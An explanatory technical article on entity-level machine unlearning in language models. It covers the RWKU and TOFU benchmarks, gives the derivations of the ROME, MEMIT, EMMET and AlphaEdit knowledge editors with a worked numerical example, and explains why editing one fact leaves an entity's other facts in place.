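# Using knowledge editing to make a language model forget an entity

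## What does it mean for a language model to forget an entity?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by running it over an enormous amount of text, and the model learns facts in the process. If asked where the actor Jackie Chan was born, it will usually answer Hong Kong. *Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove such material after training while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Researchers developed *knowledge editing* for a different purpose, to change a single answer by computing a small change to the weights, without retraining the model. The new answer can also be "I don't know", so it is natural to try using an editor for unlearning. It is much less clear how well this works when the thing to forget is an *entity*, meaning a person, place, organisation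 or work about which the model can state many facts.

The usual reason to make a model forget an entity is privacy. *OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) starts from the erasure requests that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act allow. Models do leak personal data. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the chatbot Iruda, which drew a lawsuit in 2021 after it produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Copyright is another reason. *In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) points out that a model can reproduce a protected work almost word for word, and that the model's owner may then have to remove the work. Some researchers also want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge that would help someone develop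 a biological weapon, though this is a subject area with unclear boundaries, while a person can at least be identified by name.

### One fact or the whole person

In the knowledge editing literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Jackie Chan, place of birth, Hong Kong).

*Instance-level unlearning* starts from a list of such facts, or of passages. The task is to find new weights $\theta'$ with which the model no longer gives the object $o_i$ for any listed fact $(s_i, r_i, o_i)$ but otherwise answers as before, including about the same person. If the list holds only Jackie Chan's birthplace, for example, the model should still be able to name his films. Some real requests are of this kind. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants their contact details removed but their professional achievements kept.

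*Entity-level unlearning* has no such list. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define it with two sets. The *target set* $S_T$ is everything the model knows about the entity. The *forget set* $S_F$ is the material that someone has actually collected and from which an unlearning method $H$ computes the new weights:

$$\theta' \leftarrow H(\theta, S_F), \qquad \text{score} = E(\theta', S_T).$$

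The method works from the forget set $S_F$, and the evaluation $E$ runs on the target set $S_T$. For Jackie Chan, the forget set might contain the three facts that *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) uses as its illustration: he is a martial artist and actor, he was born in Hong Kong, and he starred in *Rush Hour*. The target set contains those facts and every other film, relative, injury and anecdote that the model can produce about him. Nobody can list everything a model has learned about an entity, so the forget set is always a sample. A method can therefore suppress the answers to every prompt it worked from and still fail to make the model forget the entity.

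### What a perfect result would look like

In principle, a model has forgotten part of its training set $D$ if it behaves like a model trained only on the rest. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sets this as the goal of unlearning. Retraining from scratch without the data to be forgotten meets this goal by definition, so Choi and colleagues call it *exact* unlearning. Methods that use less compute than retraining only approximate its result.

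Savelli and colleagues say that retraining a large model often costs millions of dollars and takes weeks of computation, and each new erasure request would require retraining again. Even a developer who could afford this would have trouble finding all the relevant training data. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) observe in *RWKU* that the training data of most openly released models is inaccessible, and that a model may have learned one piece of knowledge from many scattered documents, which makes them very hard to find. For a film star, these documents would include cast lists, reviews, interviews and arguments on fan forums.

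The retraining standard does not require a model to reply "I don't know" when asked where Jackie Chan was born. A model that had never seen his name might guess, and the surname might even lead it to guess Hong Kong. Han and colleagues set a different goal. They want the model to return "Unknown" or something similar for every fact about the entity, and to behave as before on everything else. That goal is reasonable for a product, but it differs from behaving as though the data had never been there, and the two main benchmarks differ on this point.

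### Where an editor intervenes

Knowledge editors work on one component of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The model first cuts a prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a *hidden state*, a vector that passes up through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the state of token $i$ after layer $l$ as

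$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from *attention*, which brings in information from the states of earlier tokens. In the prompt "Jackie Chan was born in", the state at "Chan" can draw on "Jackie" but not on "born", so it is the same however the sentence continues. The model makes its prediction from the top-layer state of the last token, here "in", which can draw on the whole prompt.

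The term $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer), which treats each token separately and consists mainly of two weight matrices:

$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma\!\left(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)}\right)\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ normalises the incoming vector, $W_{\text{in}}$ expands it, $\sigma$ applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back to the size of the hidden state. Editing methods that follow Meng and colleagues change $W_{\text{out}}$, which they treat as a memory that returns a stored value for a given key.

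### The methods that editing competes with

Most unlearning research trains the model further instead of targeting this machinery. *Gradient ascent*, which Jang and colleagues brought to language models, reverses ordinary training by raising the prediction error on the unwanted passages. This makes the passages less probable, but if it goes on too long, the model produces gibberish. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO), proposed by Zhang and colleagues, instead minimises $\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta}\right)$, where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current and the original model assign to the unwanted answer and $\beta$ is a positive constant. With this loss, the updates shrink once the answer has become improbable. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the older technique from which NPO derives, trains the model to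 prefer a fabricated description of the entity to the true one. *Rejection tuning* trains the model on questions about the entity paired with the reply "I do not know the answer". *In-context unlearning* changes only the prompt. Pawelczyk and colleagues insert the examples to be forgotten with altered labels, while Jin and colleagues use the same name for instructing the model to act as if it had forgotten.

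### RWKU: real people

Jin and colleagues built RWKU, the Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark, around 200 famous people, and their main experiments remove one person at a time and average over 100 of them. An unlearning method receives the model and the person's name and nothing else. It has to find its own forget set, which Jin and colleagues do by having the original model write texts about the person. (Confusingly, they call their test questions the "forget set"; in most of the literature the term means the material that the method works from.)

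The test questions number 13,131, about 66 per person, and come in three forms:

- 3,268 *fill-in-the-blank* probes, sentences from the person's Wikipedia page with a piece missing;
- 2,879 *question-answer* probes, which ask for the same kind of knowledge in reworded form;
- 6,984 *adversarial* probes, which use nine tricks: a command before the question, an affirmative phrase after it, role play, multiple choice, a reversed question whose answer is the person, synonyms and aliases, a background hint, a worked example about the person, and translation into French, German or Spanish.

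Jin and colleagues generated the questions with GPT-4 and kept only those that LLaMA3 8B could answer, so a wrong answer after unlearning means that the model has changed. They score each reply by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply in the same order. Scores range from 0 to 100, and a lower score means more forgetting.

Another 11,379 questions form the *neighbour set*, which covers facts closely related to the person that the model should still know. If the target is Stephen King, the model should forget who wrote *The Shining* but remember who plays Jack Torrance in the film. These questions are scored the same way, except that higher scores are better. The following figures are for LLaMA3-Instruct 8B, and methods that involve training could update all of its weights.

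| Method | Blanks ↓ | Questions ↓ | Adversarial ↓ | Neighbours ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| In-context unlearning | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO | 46.3 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Rejection tuning | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |

One type of probe is not enough to test forgetting. After rejection tuning, the model appears to have forgotten nearly everything when asked direct questions, yet it still completes most of the fill-in-the-blank probes. Every method also damages the model's knowledge of the neighbours. In-context unlearning has the lowest forget scores here, but it depends on how well the model follows instructions. On the smaller Phi-3 Mini, the overall forget score only fell from 51.8 to 36.0.

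RWKU adds *membership tests*, which are used to infer whether a passage was in the training data. The main one compares the model's prediction error on passages about the person with its error on unrelated passages. After successful unlearning, the error should be clearly higher on the person's passages. Before any intervention, the error is 226.7 on the person's passages and 230.4 on the unrelated ones. After rejection tuning, the values are 222.7 and 226.6, which fits that method's poor result on the fill-in-the-blank questions. RWKU also includes five general-ability tests, which detect damage to abilities unrelated to the person. They cover broad knowledge (MMLU), reasoning (Big-Bench-Hard), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), factual recall (TriviaQA) and the fluency of generated text. DPO, for example, cut the TriviaQA score from 53.5 to 25.8, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the method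 rewarding the model for making things up.

A refusal, a confident falsehood and a string of nonsense all have a ROUGE-L recall near zero, because none of them contains the reference answer. The forget score alone therefore doesn't show which of these a model produced. In the examples that Jin and colleagues inspected, in-context unlearning and rejection tuning usually led to refusals, while gradient ascent, DPO and NPO tended towards wrong answers.

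### TOFU: invented authors

*TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), uses invented people instead. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the field's de facto testbed. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers on each. Maini and colleagues then taught these to a model by *fine-tuning*, a short extra round of training, which raised Llama-2-7B's ROUGE score on the questions from 0.36 to 0.98. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent).

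Because the fictitious authors in TOFU appear nowhere else, every question in the target set is known. It is also practical to build the ideal model, called the *retain model*, by fine-tuning a fresh copy on only the remaining authors, so that it never sees the authors to be forgotten. TOFU scores forgetting by how closely the unlearned model resembles the retain model.

The comparison rests on the *truth ratio*. For a question $q$, GPT-4 supplies a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and a set $A$ of five false answers in the same style. If the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, a false answer says romance. Then

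$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where the exponents correct for the length of each answer in tokens. The ratio is small when the model favours the truth and rises as the preference disappears. Maini and colleagues compute it for every question about the forgotten authors, once with the unlearned model and once with the retain model, and apply a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks at the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The p-value of this test is the *forget quality*. A high value means that the test cannot tell the models apart, so here, unlike in RWKU, higher is better. For the 20-author split, the fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B starts at about $2 \times 10^{-19}$.

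This measure also penalises forgetting too much. If a model rates the truth as less likely than an ignorant model would, it also differs from the retain model, which may be part of why Zhang and colleagues saw the forget quality of gradient ascent rise briefly and then collapse. Comparing values across splits requires caution because the smallest forget set has 40 questions and the largest has 400, and the same gap between distributions gives a much lower p-value with 400.

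*Model utility* measures how well the model retains its other knowledge. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers (answer probability, ROUGE and truth ratio, each measured on the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts), so a single value near zero makes the whole score low. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried, including gradient ascent, reached the customary 0.05 threshold for forgetting when the task was to remove two authors. Some methods reached it on the larger sets, but the resulting models were no longer usable.

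Neither RWKU nor TOFU fully represents the people most likely to request erasure. Maini and colleagues expect these to be private individuals who appear only a few times in the training data, and they question what it would mean for a model to forget a president or a pop star. RWKU tests famous people of this kind. TOFU imitates private individuals, but its fictional authors enter the model through fine-tuning, and Ma and colleagues found that entities learned this way are easier to unlearn than those learned in the original training. TOFU's scoring also does not carry over to real people, because it requires a perfectly unlearned model for comparison. Choi and colleagues had no such model for their 20 real entities from Wikipedia, so they had to drop the p-value.

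## How does a rank-one edit change a single answer?

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is the easiest editor to follow in detail. Meng and colleagues built it to test the hypothesis that a model stores facts in particular MLP layers. If it does, rewriting the weights of one such layer should be enough to change a fact. Later editors such as MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit keep most of ROME's procedure and differ mainly in the formula for the weight change. All four are *locate-then-edit* methods, which pick the layers that seem to hold a fact and then compute a change to the weights there.

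### Causal tracing

Causal tracing measures how much each hidden state contributes to a correct answer. Meng and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran it three times on each prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, they recorded every hidden state and the probability of the right answer.
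2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's name, so that the model lost most of the information about which building the sentence describes.
3. In the restored run, they repeated the corrupted run but put back one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer.

The rise in probability from the second run to the third is the *indirect effect* of that hidden state. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.5 per cent in the corrupted run. Restoring a single state at the last subject token (here "Needle") in layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the drop.

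States at the end of the prompt also matter, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from them. The strong effect at the end of the subject's name was new. To find its source, Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs, over ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. They concluded that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add the subject's properties to the hidden state, and that attention in later layers then carries this information to the end of the prompt.

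This pattern holds on average, but some names don't fit it. For a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered. When Han and colleagues repeated the tracing on 100 of the famous people in RWKU, they also found that the MLPs had more influence than attention.

Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and they chose layer 18 for GPT-2 XL. This agrees with the tracing results, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports "surprising differences" between where causal methods locate a fact and where editing works. An edit can succeed by overriding an answer from elsewhere in the model, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

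### The MLP as a store of keys and values

ROME treats the MLP's second weight matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, as a store of memories. The vector that enters the matrix is a *key* $k$, the address of a memory, and the vector that comes out is a *value* $v$, the memory's content. Looking up a memory is the multiplication $v = W_{\text{out}}k$.

Suppose training has given the model many such pairs, with the keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$. A single matrix $W$ has to map every key to its value. In GPT-2 XL a key has 6,400 entries, so $W$ can match at most 6,400 independent keys exactly. Beyond that it can only fit the pairs approximately, and ROME assumes that $W$ minimises the squared error $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$. This is an idealisation, because training adjusted $W$ to predict text. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME has to add one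 new pair $(k_*, v_*)$ to those $W$ already stores.

### Reading the key

ROME runs the model on short texts that end with the subject's name and records the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the name. Words after the name cannot affect this vector, but words before it can, so ROME averages over $N$ random prefixes $x_j$:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s).$$

Here $s$ is the subject's name, $x_j + s$ is the prefix followed by the name, and $k(\cdot)$ is the key at the final token of that text. The model generates the prefixes itself. The main text of the ROME paper describes 50 prefixes, each 2 to 10 tokens long, while its appendix gives 20. The averaging helps a little. Without prefixes, ROME's overall score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1 out of 100. More recent work still computes keys this way, including *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which adapts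 editing to unlearning.

When the relation follows the name in a prompt, the key can't encode the relation, although some papers describe it as encoding both the subject and the relation. "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle was designed by" give the same key at "Needle", so the information that the edit concerns a location has to enter through the value.

### Choosing the new value

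The next step is to find an MLP output that leads the model to answer "Paris". ROME doesn't change any weights yet. It replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and improves $z$ by gradient descent. The final value is the vector that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{G(m:=z)}\!\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(P_{G(m:=z)}[x \mid p'] \,\big\|\, P_G[x \mid p']\right).$$

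In this formula, $G$ is the original model and $G(m:=z)$ is the same model with the trial vector in place. The prompt $p$ is "The Space Needle is in downtown", $o^*$ is the new answer "Paris", and the $x_j$ are random prefixes as before. The first term is small when the model gives "Paris" a high probability after every prefix.

Many vectors would achieve this, including some that change the model's whole idea of what the Space Needle is. Meng and colleagues call this *essence drift*, and the second term is meant to limit it. The term compares the model's predictions for the next word $x$ after a second prompt $p'$, "The Space Needle is a", with and without the trial vector. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of predictions agree and grows as they differ more. The constant $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$, which Meng and colleagues set to 100, weights this term.

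The penalty doesn't always work. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote in one sample that Microsoft had used *Sonic Drift 2* for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. The penalty is also counterproductive for entity-level unlearning, because it preserves the way a model completes "Jackie Chan is a", which is part of what the model should forget.

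### Computing the weight change

ROME now has a key and a value, and it needs a new matrix $\hat W$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ while disturbing the stored pairs as little as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*.$$

The solution takes a few lines of algebra. Let $C = KK^\top$, a square matrix that records how strongly the stored keys use each direction. Since the original $W$ minimises the same error without the constraint, it satisfies $WC = VK^\top$. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, an unknown column vector $\Lambda$, changes this condition to

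$$\hat W C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top.$$

Subtracting the first condition from the second leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, so the change is $\Delta W = \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$. Requiring that $(W + \Delta W)k_* = v_*$ then determines $\Lambda$, and the result is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The column $v_* - Wk_*$ is the *residual*, the difference between the intended output and the layer's current output for $k_*$. The row $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$ determines how much of the residual is added to the output for each incoming key. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the output for $k_*$ changes by exactly the residual.

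A rank-one edit is named for the matrix it adds to the weights, which is one column times one row and therefore has rank one. For any input key, the edit can only add a multiple of the same residual to the output. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the trace that this structure leaves in the weights to identify the edited layer.

Nobody has a list of the keys a model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 key vectors collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. The estimate only needs to be right up to a constant factor, because that factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) derives the same formula without assuming that $W$ is the best compromise, by requiring instead that the layer's outputs for the stored keys change as little as possible.

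### A worked example

The calculation fits on a few lines if keys and values have only two entries. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the moment the layer returns $Wk_* = (1, 1)$, so the residual is $(0, 2) - (1, 1) = (-1, 1)$. The inverse of $C$ divides the second entry of the key by 4, which gives $C^{-1}k_* = (1,\ 0.25)$. The denominator is $1 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1 = 1.25$, and dividing the row by it gives $(0.8,\ 0.2)$. The update is therefore

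$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 & -0.2 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.2 \\ 0.8 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives $(0.2 - 0.2,\ 0.8 + 1.2) = (0, 2)$, which is $v_*$ as required.

The row $(0.8,\ 0.2)$ reflects $C$. The two entries of $k_*$ are equal, but the stored keys use the second direction more, so the edit relies mostly on the first. An editor that ignored $C$ would use the row $(0.5,\ 0.5)$. That would also send $k_*$ to $v_*$, but the total squared change in the outputs for the stored keys would be 2.5 instead of 1.6. The chosen row also determines how much the edit affects any other key.

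### MEMIT: many facts at once

ROME makes one edit at a time, and its edits interfere when they accumulate. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it worked well for up to 10 facts and deteriorated from 32 onwards, according to Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their method, MEMIT, computes one update for a whole batch. Let $K$ now hold the keys of the facts to be edited and $M$ the values that the layer should return for them, while $K_r$ and $M_r$ hold the keys and values to be preserved. MEMIT looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

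$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K - M \rVert^2 + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_r - M_r \rVert^2,$$

and this ordinary least-squares problem has the solution

$$\Delta = RK^\top\left(K_rK_r^\top + KK^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = M - WK.$$

Each column of $R$ is the residual for one fact, so a batch of $u$ facts gives an update of rank at most $u$, which is still low for a matrix with thousands of columns. As in ROME, $K_rK_r^\top$ is estimated from sampled text, here as the average of $kk^\top$ over the sample multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ favours preserving old outputs over making the new edits. A typical value is 15,000.

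ROME forces the edited layer to return the new output exactly, but MEMIT does not. Applying MEMIT's formula to the worked example, with $K_rK_r^\top = C$, gives the row $(0.44,\ 0.11)$ instead of $(0.8,\ 0.2)$. The edited layer then returns about $(0.44,\ 1.56)$ for $k_*$, which is five ninths of the way from the old output to the intended one.

The shortfall can grow with batch size. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, used MEMIT to edit Llama-2-7B and found that 98.5 per cent of edits succeeded in a batch of 200 facts but 86.8 per cent in a batch of 1,000. They explain this by showing that the change at each key mixes the residuals of all the facts in the batch, and that facts about the same subject affect each other most.

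MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. Its causal tracing on GPT-J pointed to layers 3 to 8, and Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues edit all six, on the grounds that smaller changes to each set of weights make the result more robust. They proceed as follows:

1. For each fact, they look for a vector $\delta$ that produces the new answer when they add it to the hidden state at the last subject token in layer 8. This works in place of choosing an MLP output, since each MLP's output is itself added to the hidden state.
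2. They update layer 3 so that it supplies one sixth of $\delta$.
3. They run the model again, because the change in layer 3 alters the keys in all later layers, and measure how much of $\delta$ is still missing.
4. They update layer 4 to supply one fifth of what is missing, layer 5 to supply a quarter, and so on, until layer 8 has to supply all of the remainder.

The formula for $\delta$ published by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues has no term against essence drift, but MEMIT uses one in practice. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists the original settings for GPT-J, which include a weight of 0.0625 on this Kullback-Leibler term and a cap on the length of $\delta$ at three quarters of the hidden state's length. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) uses the same weight for EMMET on Llama 3.

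### EMMET: exact edits in a batch

Gupta and colleagues point out that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same two goals, preserving the outputs for old keys and memorising the new pairs. They differ in that ROME requires the new pairs to be exact, while MEMIT only minimises the error. EMMET fills the gap by requiring exact outputs for a whole batch:

$$\Delta = R\left(K^\top C^{-1} K\right)^{-1} K^\top C^{-1}.$$

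With a single fact, $K$ is a single column and this becomes the ROME formula.

A batch edit can be exact only if the keys in the batch are independent. Two facts about the same subject have practically the same key, and no matrix can return two different values for one key. Gupta and colleagues suggest checking each batch first and removing facts whose keys depend on others, but this would remove nearly all of a batch about one entity. Even when the keys are independent, inverting $K^\top C^{-1}K$ can produce large numerical errors, so Gupta and colleagues first add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it, $\alpha I$ with $\alpha = 0.1$.

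That correction loses some of the exactness and makes EMMET more similar to MEMIT than their descriptions suggest. If $K_rK_r^\top$ in MEMIT is $\lambda C$, we can rearrange its formula into the corrected EMMET formula, with $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$. This is consistent with the results of Gupta and colleagues, who measured similar performance for the two methods in batches of up to 10,000 facts.

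For single edits, the hard constraint makes little difference on some models. Gupta and colleagues edited 1,000 facts one at a time, in one layer. On GPT-J, both ROME and MEMIT succeeded on every prompt used for editing and on about 97 per cent of rephrased prompts. On Llama-2-7B, ROME succeeded on 96.7 per cent of rephrased prompts and MEMIT on 91.7 per cent.

### AlphaEdit: changing only unused directions

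MEMIT's formula balances errors on the new facts against errors on the old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this trade-off by allowing only changes $\Delta$ whose rows are orthogonal to the preserved keys $K_r$, so that $\Delta K_r = 0$. Then $(W + \Delta)K_r = WK_r$, and the layer's output for every preserved key stays the same. The rows of $\Delta$ lie in what the paper calls the *null space* of $K_r$.

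To find these directions, they decompose $K_rK_r^\top$ into its eigenvectors. The eigenvalue of each one measures how much the preserved keys use that direction. They keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at most 0.01 as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$ and form the projection $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$. Multiplying a change by $P$ removes every part of it that lies along a direction in use. For a first batch of edits, the update is

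$$\Delta = RK^\top P\left(KK^\top P + I\right)^{-1},$$

where the identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on the size of the change. When earlier edits have already altered the model, Fang and colleagues add a term $K_pK_p^\top P$ inside the brackets, with $K_p$ holding the keys of those edits, so that new edits do not undo them.

In the worked example, $C = \operatorname{diag}(1, 4)$ has no small eigenvalue, so AlphaEdit could not change anything. If $C$ were $\operatorname{diag}(0, 4)$, AlphaEdit could edit along the first direction. The update would then use the row $(0.5,\ 0)$ and leave the output for every preserved key unchanged, since those keys would have zero as their first entry. Because of the size penalty, the output for $k_*$ would move only halfway to $v_*$.

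The protection is only approximate, because eigenvalues in a real model are rarely exactly zero and the method treats those below a cut-off as if they were. It also applies only to the keys in the sample, which Fang and colleagues take from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. The projection takes little compute, however, because it doesn't depend on the facts to be edited, so an editor can compute it once for each layer and reuse it.

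### Editors with a side memory

Some editors leave the original weights unchanged. *Aging with GRACE* (2022) stores each edit as a key, a value and a radius. When a hidden state falls within the radius of a stored key, the stored value replaces the layer's usual output. *WISE* (2024) combines a side memory with a step that merges models, and is meant to make edits reliable, apply them to rephrased questions and preserve the model's other knowledge.

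### How researchers test an edit

The usual tests ask whether an edit took effect, whether it carries over to other wordings, and whether it left other facts alone. Meng and colleagues built a dataset for this, CounterFact, with 21,919 false facts such as a Space Needle in Paris. For each one they report three percentages:

- *Success* is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, on the prompt used for the edit.
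- *Paraphrase success* is the same share on rephrased prompts.
- *Neighbourhood success* is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the correct answer is still the more likely one. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the model should still place the Louvre there.

An older dataset, zsRE, tests specificity with randomly chosen facts instead. Meng and colleagues found that this test hardly detects damage, because an edit is most likely to affect closely related subjects. They also check whether the edited model's text has become repetitive. The CounterFact results below, all in percentages, come from Meng and colleagues for single edits, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues for 10,000 edits, and Fang and colleagues for 2,000 edits in sequence.

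| Model and number of edits | Editor | Success ↑ | Paraphrases ↑ | Neighbours ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, one | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 | None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| | ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, 2,000 | None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
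| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

ROME works as its derivation implies when it edits one fact at a time. It changes the answer in nearly all wordings and lowers the score on the neighbours by under 3 points, compared with almost 38 for ordinary fine-tuning. After 10,000 edits in a row, its scores are all close to 50 per cent, which is what guessing between the two answers would give. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit performs far better than MEMIT over long sequences of edits, but it still loses about 22 points on the neighbours. MEMIT collapses on Llama 3, but on GPT-J it still had a success rate of 98.6 per cent after the same number of sequential edits.

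These success rates somewhat overstate how well the edits work. Dai and colleagues object that a model can give the new answer a higher probability than the old one and still generate something else, so they check the text it generates. They also put unrelated text before the prompt. After MEMIT edited 200 facts in Llama-2-7B, accuracy was 98.5 per cent on the bare prompts, 84.2 per cent with five tokens in front and 77.4 per cent with 50.

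The standard tests also omit other facts about the edited subject, which matter more for forgetting an entity. The paraphrases only reword the prompt for the edited fact, and the neighbourhood prompts concern other subjects. After an edit to the Space Needle's location, none of these prompts covers its designer or opening date.

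## Why does editing one fact leave the entity's other facts in place?

Suppose ROME makes a model answer "Paris" when asked where Jackie Chan was born. The model can still name his films, for two reasons. Some prompts about him produce a different key, so the edit adds little to the layer's output. Others produce exactly the same key and receive the whole edit, but it was computed to change the birthplace answer and has little effect on other answers.

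Both points are deduced from the ROME and MEMIT formulas. The results in the next five subsections also come from reasoning, not measurement, except where a source is named.

### How far an edit reaches

For any other key $k'$, the ROME formula gives the change in the layer's output as

$$\Delta W k' = s\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k'}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The number $s$ is the *overlap* between $k'$ and the edited key $k_*$. At $s = 1$ the prompt receives the full edit, and at $s = 0$ it receives none of it. A negative overlap moves the output the opposite way, and the overlap can be greater than 1 if $k'$ is longer than $k_*$.

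In the worked example, $C = \operatorname{diag}(1, 4)$, $k_* = (1, 1)$ and the residual is $(-1, 1)$. For the key $k' = (1, -1)$, the overlap is $s = (1 - 0.25) / 1.25 = 0.6$, so the layer's output moves from $(1, -1)$ to $(0.4, -0.4)$. For the key $(0, 1)$, the overlap is $0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2$, so the output moves from $(0, 1)$ to $(-0.2, 1.2)$.

Overlap differs from ordinary geometric similarity. For example, the key $(1, -1)$ is perpendicular to $k_*$ but receives more than half of the edit. The two keys match in the first direction, and $C^{-1}$ gives the second direction little weight because the stored keys have large components in it.

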